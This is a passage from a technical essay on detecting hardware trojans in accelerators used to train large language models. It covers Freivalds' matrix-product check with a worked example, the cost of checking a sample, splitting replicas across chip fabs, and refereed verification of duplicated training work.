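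The reference therefore has to come from independent hardware with enough memory for the whole 810-gigabyte model. Computing a reference from one text sequence would take a sixteenth of the arithmetic that a Llama 3 replica does in a step, which is the work of eight of its GPUs. If the independent chips were a hundred times slower than those GPUs, the operator would need about 800 of them to finish in the same time. That is possible in a large data centre, but a gradient from a single sequence would be four times as noisy as one from a full replica.

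*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) suggests a better division of labour for custom chips in general. An advanced but untrusted chip does the computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. A slower, trusted chip, perhaps from an older fab that the buyer controls, only checks the proof. Matrix multiplication has a simple check that doesn't require a proof.

### Freivalds' check

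Suppose an accelerator reports that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Freivalds' algorithm checks whether C = AB by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r. The verifier computes Br first, then multiplies A by the resulting vector, so it never has to multiply two matrices. If C is correct, the two results agree for every r, apart from rounding, and if C is wrong, they will probably differ.

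The row-sum checksums that ByteDance and others use against accidental errors are the same test with r = (1, 1, …, 1). Everyone knows that vector, so a trojan's designer can choose errors that cancel. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

and suppose the chip returns [23 18; 39 54] instead. All four entries are wrong, but every row and column still has the correct sum. With r = (2, 5), the verifier calculates:

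1. Br = (5 × 2 + 6 × 5, 7 × 2 + 8 × 5) = (40, 54)
2. A(Br) = (1 × 40 + 2 × 54, 3 × 40 + 4 × 54) = (148, 336)
3. Cr for the chip's answer = (23 × 2 + 18 × 5, 39 × 2 + 54 × 5) = (136, 348)

The results differ, so the answer is wrong. If the attacker had known r, they could have chosen errors that cancel for (2, 5) too.

The vector must therefore stay secret until the chip's answer is fixed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a system that freezes the product the GPU returns, then draws the random vectors inside a protected verifier, and from then on uses only the frozen copy. Using only the frozen copy prevents a chip from sending the verifier a correct product and passing a wrong one to the next layer.

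If the entries of r are random 0s and 1s, a wrong product passes with probability at most one half. Ten independent vectors reduce this to less than one in a thousand. *Maverick* (2026) gives a much stronger guarantee for arithmetic in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. In that case, a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field, so a single vector can be enough.

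Training uses rounded numbers, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Veit tested the check by altering single entries of a product. It caught no errors at or below half its threshold, 48% to 83% of errors exactly at the threshold, and all errors at or above 1.5 times the threshold. A trojan that adds only tiny errors would pass. The occasional test for a constant bias could find some of these trojans, but not one that is dormant during the test.

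### Why an operator can check only a sample

Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations (2 × 8,192³). Freivalds' check multiplies three matrices by a vector, which takes about 403 million operations (6 × 8,192²). That is about 2,700 times fewer, and a CPU can easily do it. Even with ten vectors, the check takes about 270 times fewer operations than the full multiplication.

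Moving the data takes longer than computing the product. Each matrix has 67 million entries, so at two bytes per entry the three matrices take up about 400 megabytes. Sending them over a link of 50 gigabytes per second takes 8 milliseconds, while a GPU working at the speeds Meta reported computes the product in under 3 milliseconds.

At each step, a GPU in Llama 3's main layout does as much arithmetic as about 2,300 of these products. Sending all of them to a verifier would take 18 seconds, three times as long as the step. Sending a random 1% would take about 0.2 seconds. The verifier could save some of this traffic because the same weights appear in many products within a step. *Slalom* (2018), which runs Freivalds' check inside trusted hardware during inference, similarly saves work by reusing its secret vectors and calculating part of the check in advance, since the weights never change.

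A small sample works best when many chips return errors at once. If each of the 16,384 GPUs returned one wrong product in the same step, a 1% sample would include about 164 of them, but it would miss a lone wrong product 99 times out of 100. Freivalds' check is therefore strongest where robust aggregation fails, and a robust rule can limit the damage from the isolated errors that the sample misses.

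The GPU could avoid the traffic by running the check itself. In Veit's measurements for 32-bit products of the same size, a check using ten vectors added 2.5% to the multiplication time on an H100 and 4.7% on an MI300X. For larger matrices in bfloat16, it added 2.7% and 1.6%, respectively. Running the check on the GPU is useful against accidental defects, but a trojan could corrupt the check as well as the product.

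The check also covers only matrix multiplication. The operator would need to recompute a sample of the other computations on independent hardware, particularly the optimizer's updates, because an error in those updates reaches every replica.

### A second fab

An operator could instead buy accelerators from two fabs. Chip vendors often don't make their own chips. TSMC, for example, makes both NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's MI300X. Buying both chips protects against a trojan in one vendor's design, but not against one added in TSMC's factories.

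Suppose 64 of 128 replicas use chips from fab A and 64 use chips from fab B, and a trigger activates every trojan in fab A's chips. The two groups' gradients now disagree, and the difference may be obvious, but a robust rule can't identify the correct group because no rule works once half the workers are corrupted. An uneven split doesn't help, because with only two fabs, one always supplies at least half the replicas. If one fab supplied 80 and the other 48, the rule would follow the larger group even if that group was corrupted.

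A small trusted computer can settle the dispute if both groups repeat the same work. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea back to research from the 1980s and 1990s on a weak verifier that questions two powerful computers, at least one of them honest. *Verde* (2025) applies it to machine learning:

1. Two groups train on the same data and store hashes of their intermediate results.
2. If the final results differ, a referee finds the first training step where the hashes disagree.
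3. Within that step, it finds the first operation where they disagree.
4. The referee repeats only that operation and sees which group was wrong.

A CPU that does a trillion operations per second can repeat the multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in about a second. The referee can therefore be thousands of times slower than the machines it checks, but it still has to come from a source the operator trusts.

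Having both groups do all the work would at least double the computation, but an operator could duplicate only a random sample of it. At each step, one replica from fab B could repeat the work of a randomly chosen replica from fab A, which adds less than 1% to the computation. This would detect a trojan that corrupted all of fab A's replicas together at the first affected step, even if the trojan responded to particular weights. A trojan that corrupted a single replica at a single step would usually go undetected.

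The two makes of chip also have to produce identical bits when they are working correctly. *Verde* includes a library of operations that give identical results across different hardware, covering everything needed for the Llama models. The library is currently written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, so it would need rewriting for other companies' chips. It is also slow, although the total computation stays below ten times that of a single ordinary run.

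### A third fab

With three fabs, none has to supply half the replicas. If the replicas are split 43, 43 and 42, a trojan from one fab can corrupt at most 43. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum can tolerate that many, but Bulyan can tolerate only 31. In the long-sequence phase, Llama 3's 8 replicas would split into 3, 3 and 2. The median could still tolerate a trojan from any one fab, but Krum could not if that fab supplied 3 replicas.

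Each replica has to contain chips from only one fab. If an operator mixed chips from all three fabs within every replica, one malicious fab could corrupt all 128.

Keeping corrupted replicas below half prevents the worst outcome, but the remaining guarantee is weak. With f = 43, the smallest possible robustness coefficient is 43/42, or about 1, so even the best rule guarantees no more accuracy than picking one honest replica's gradient at random. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* could move the median by 0.65σ in every entry, compared with 0.11σ for 12 corrupted replicas. At the noise levels that Aach and colleagues measured, this error would be longer than the true gradient and could reverse the update. Aiming such an attack would be difficult for a circuit alone, but might be possible for software running on the chips.

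To keep any one fab down to 12 replicas, the operator would need eleven independent fabs, and far fewer than that make advanced accelerators. Chips from three fabs are more useful for comparing repeated work. If one replica from each of two other fabs repeats a randomly chosen replica's work, the operator can identify which of the three is wrong by majority vote, without a trusted referee. This adds only two replicas to a cluster of 128, about 1.6% more computing power, and it works even if the original 128 all come from the same fab.
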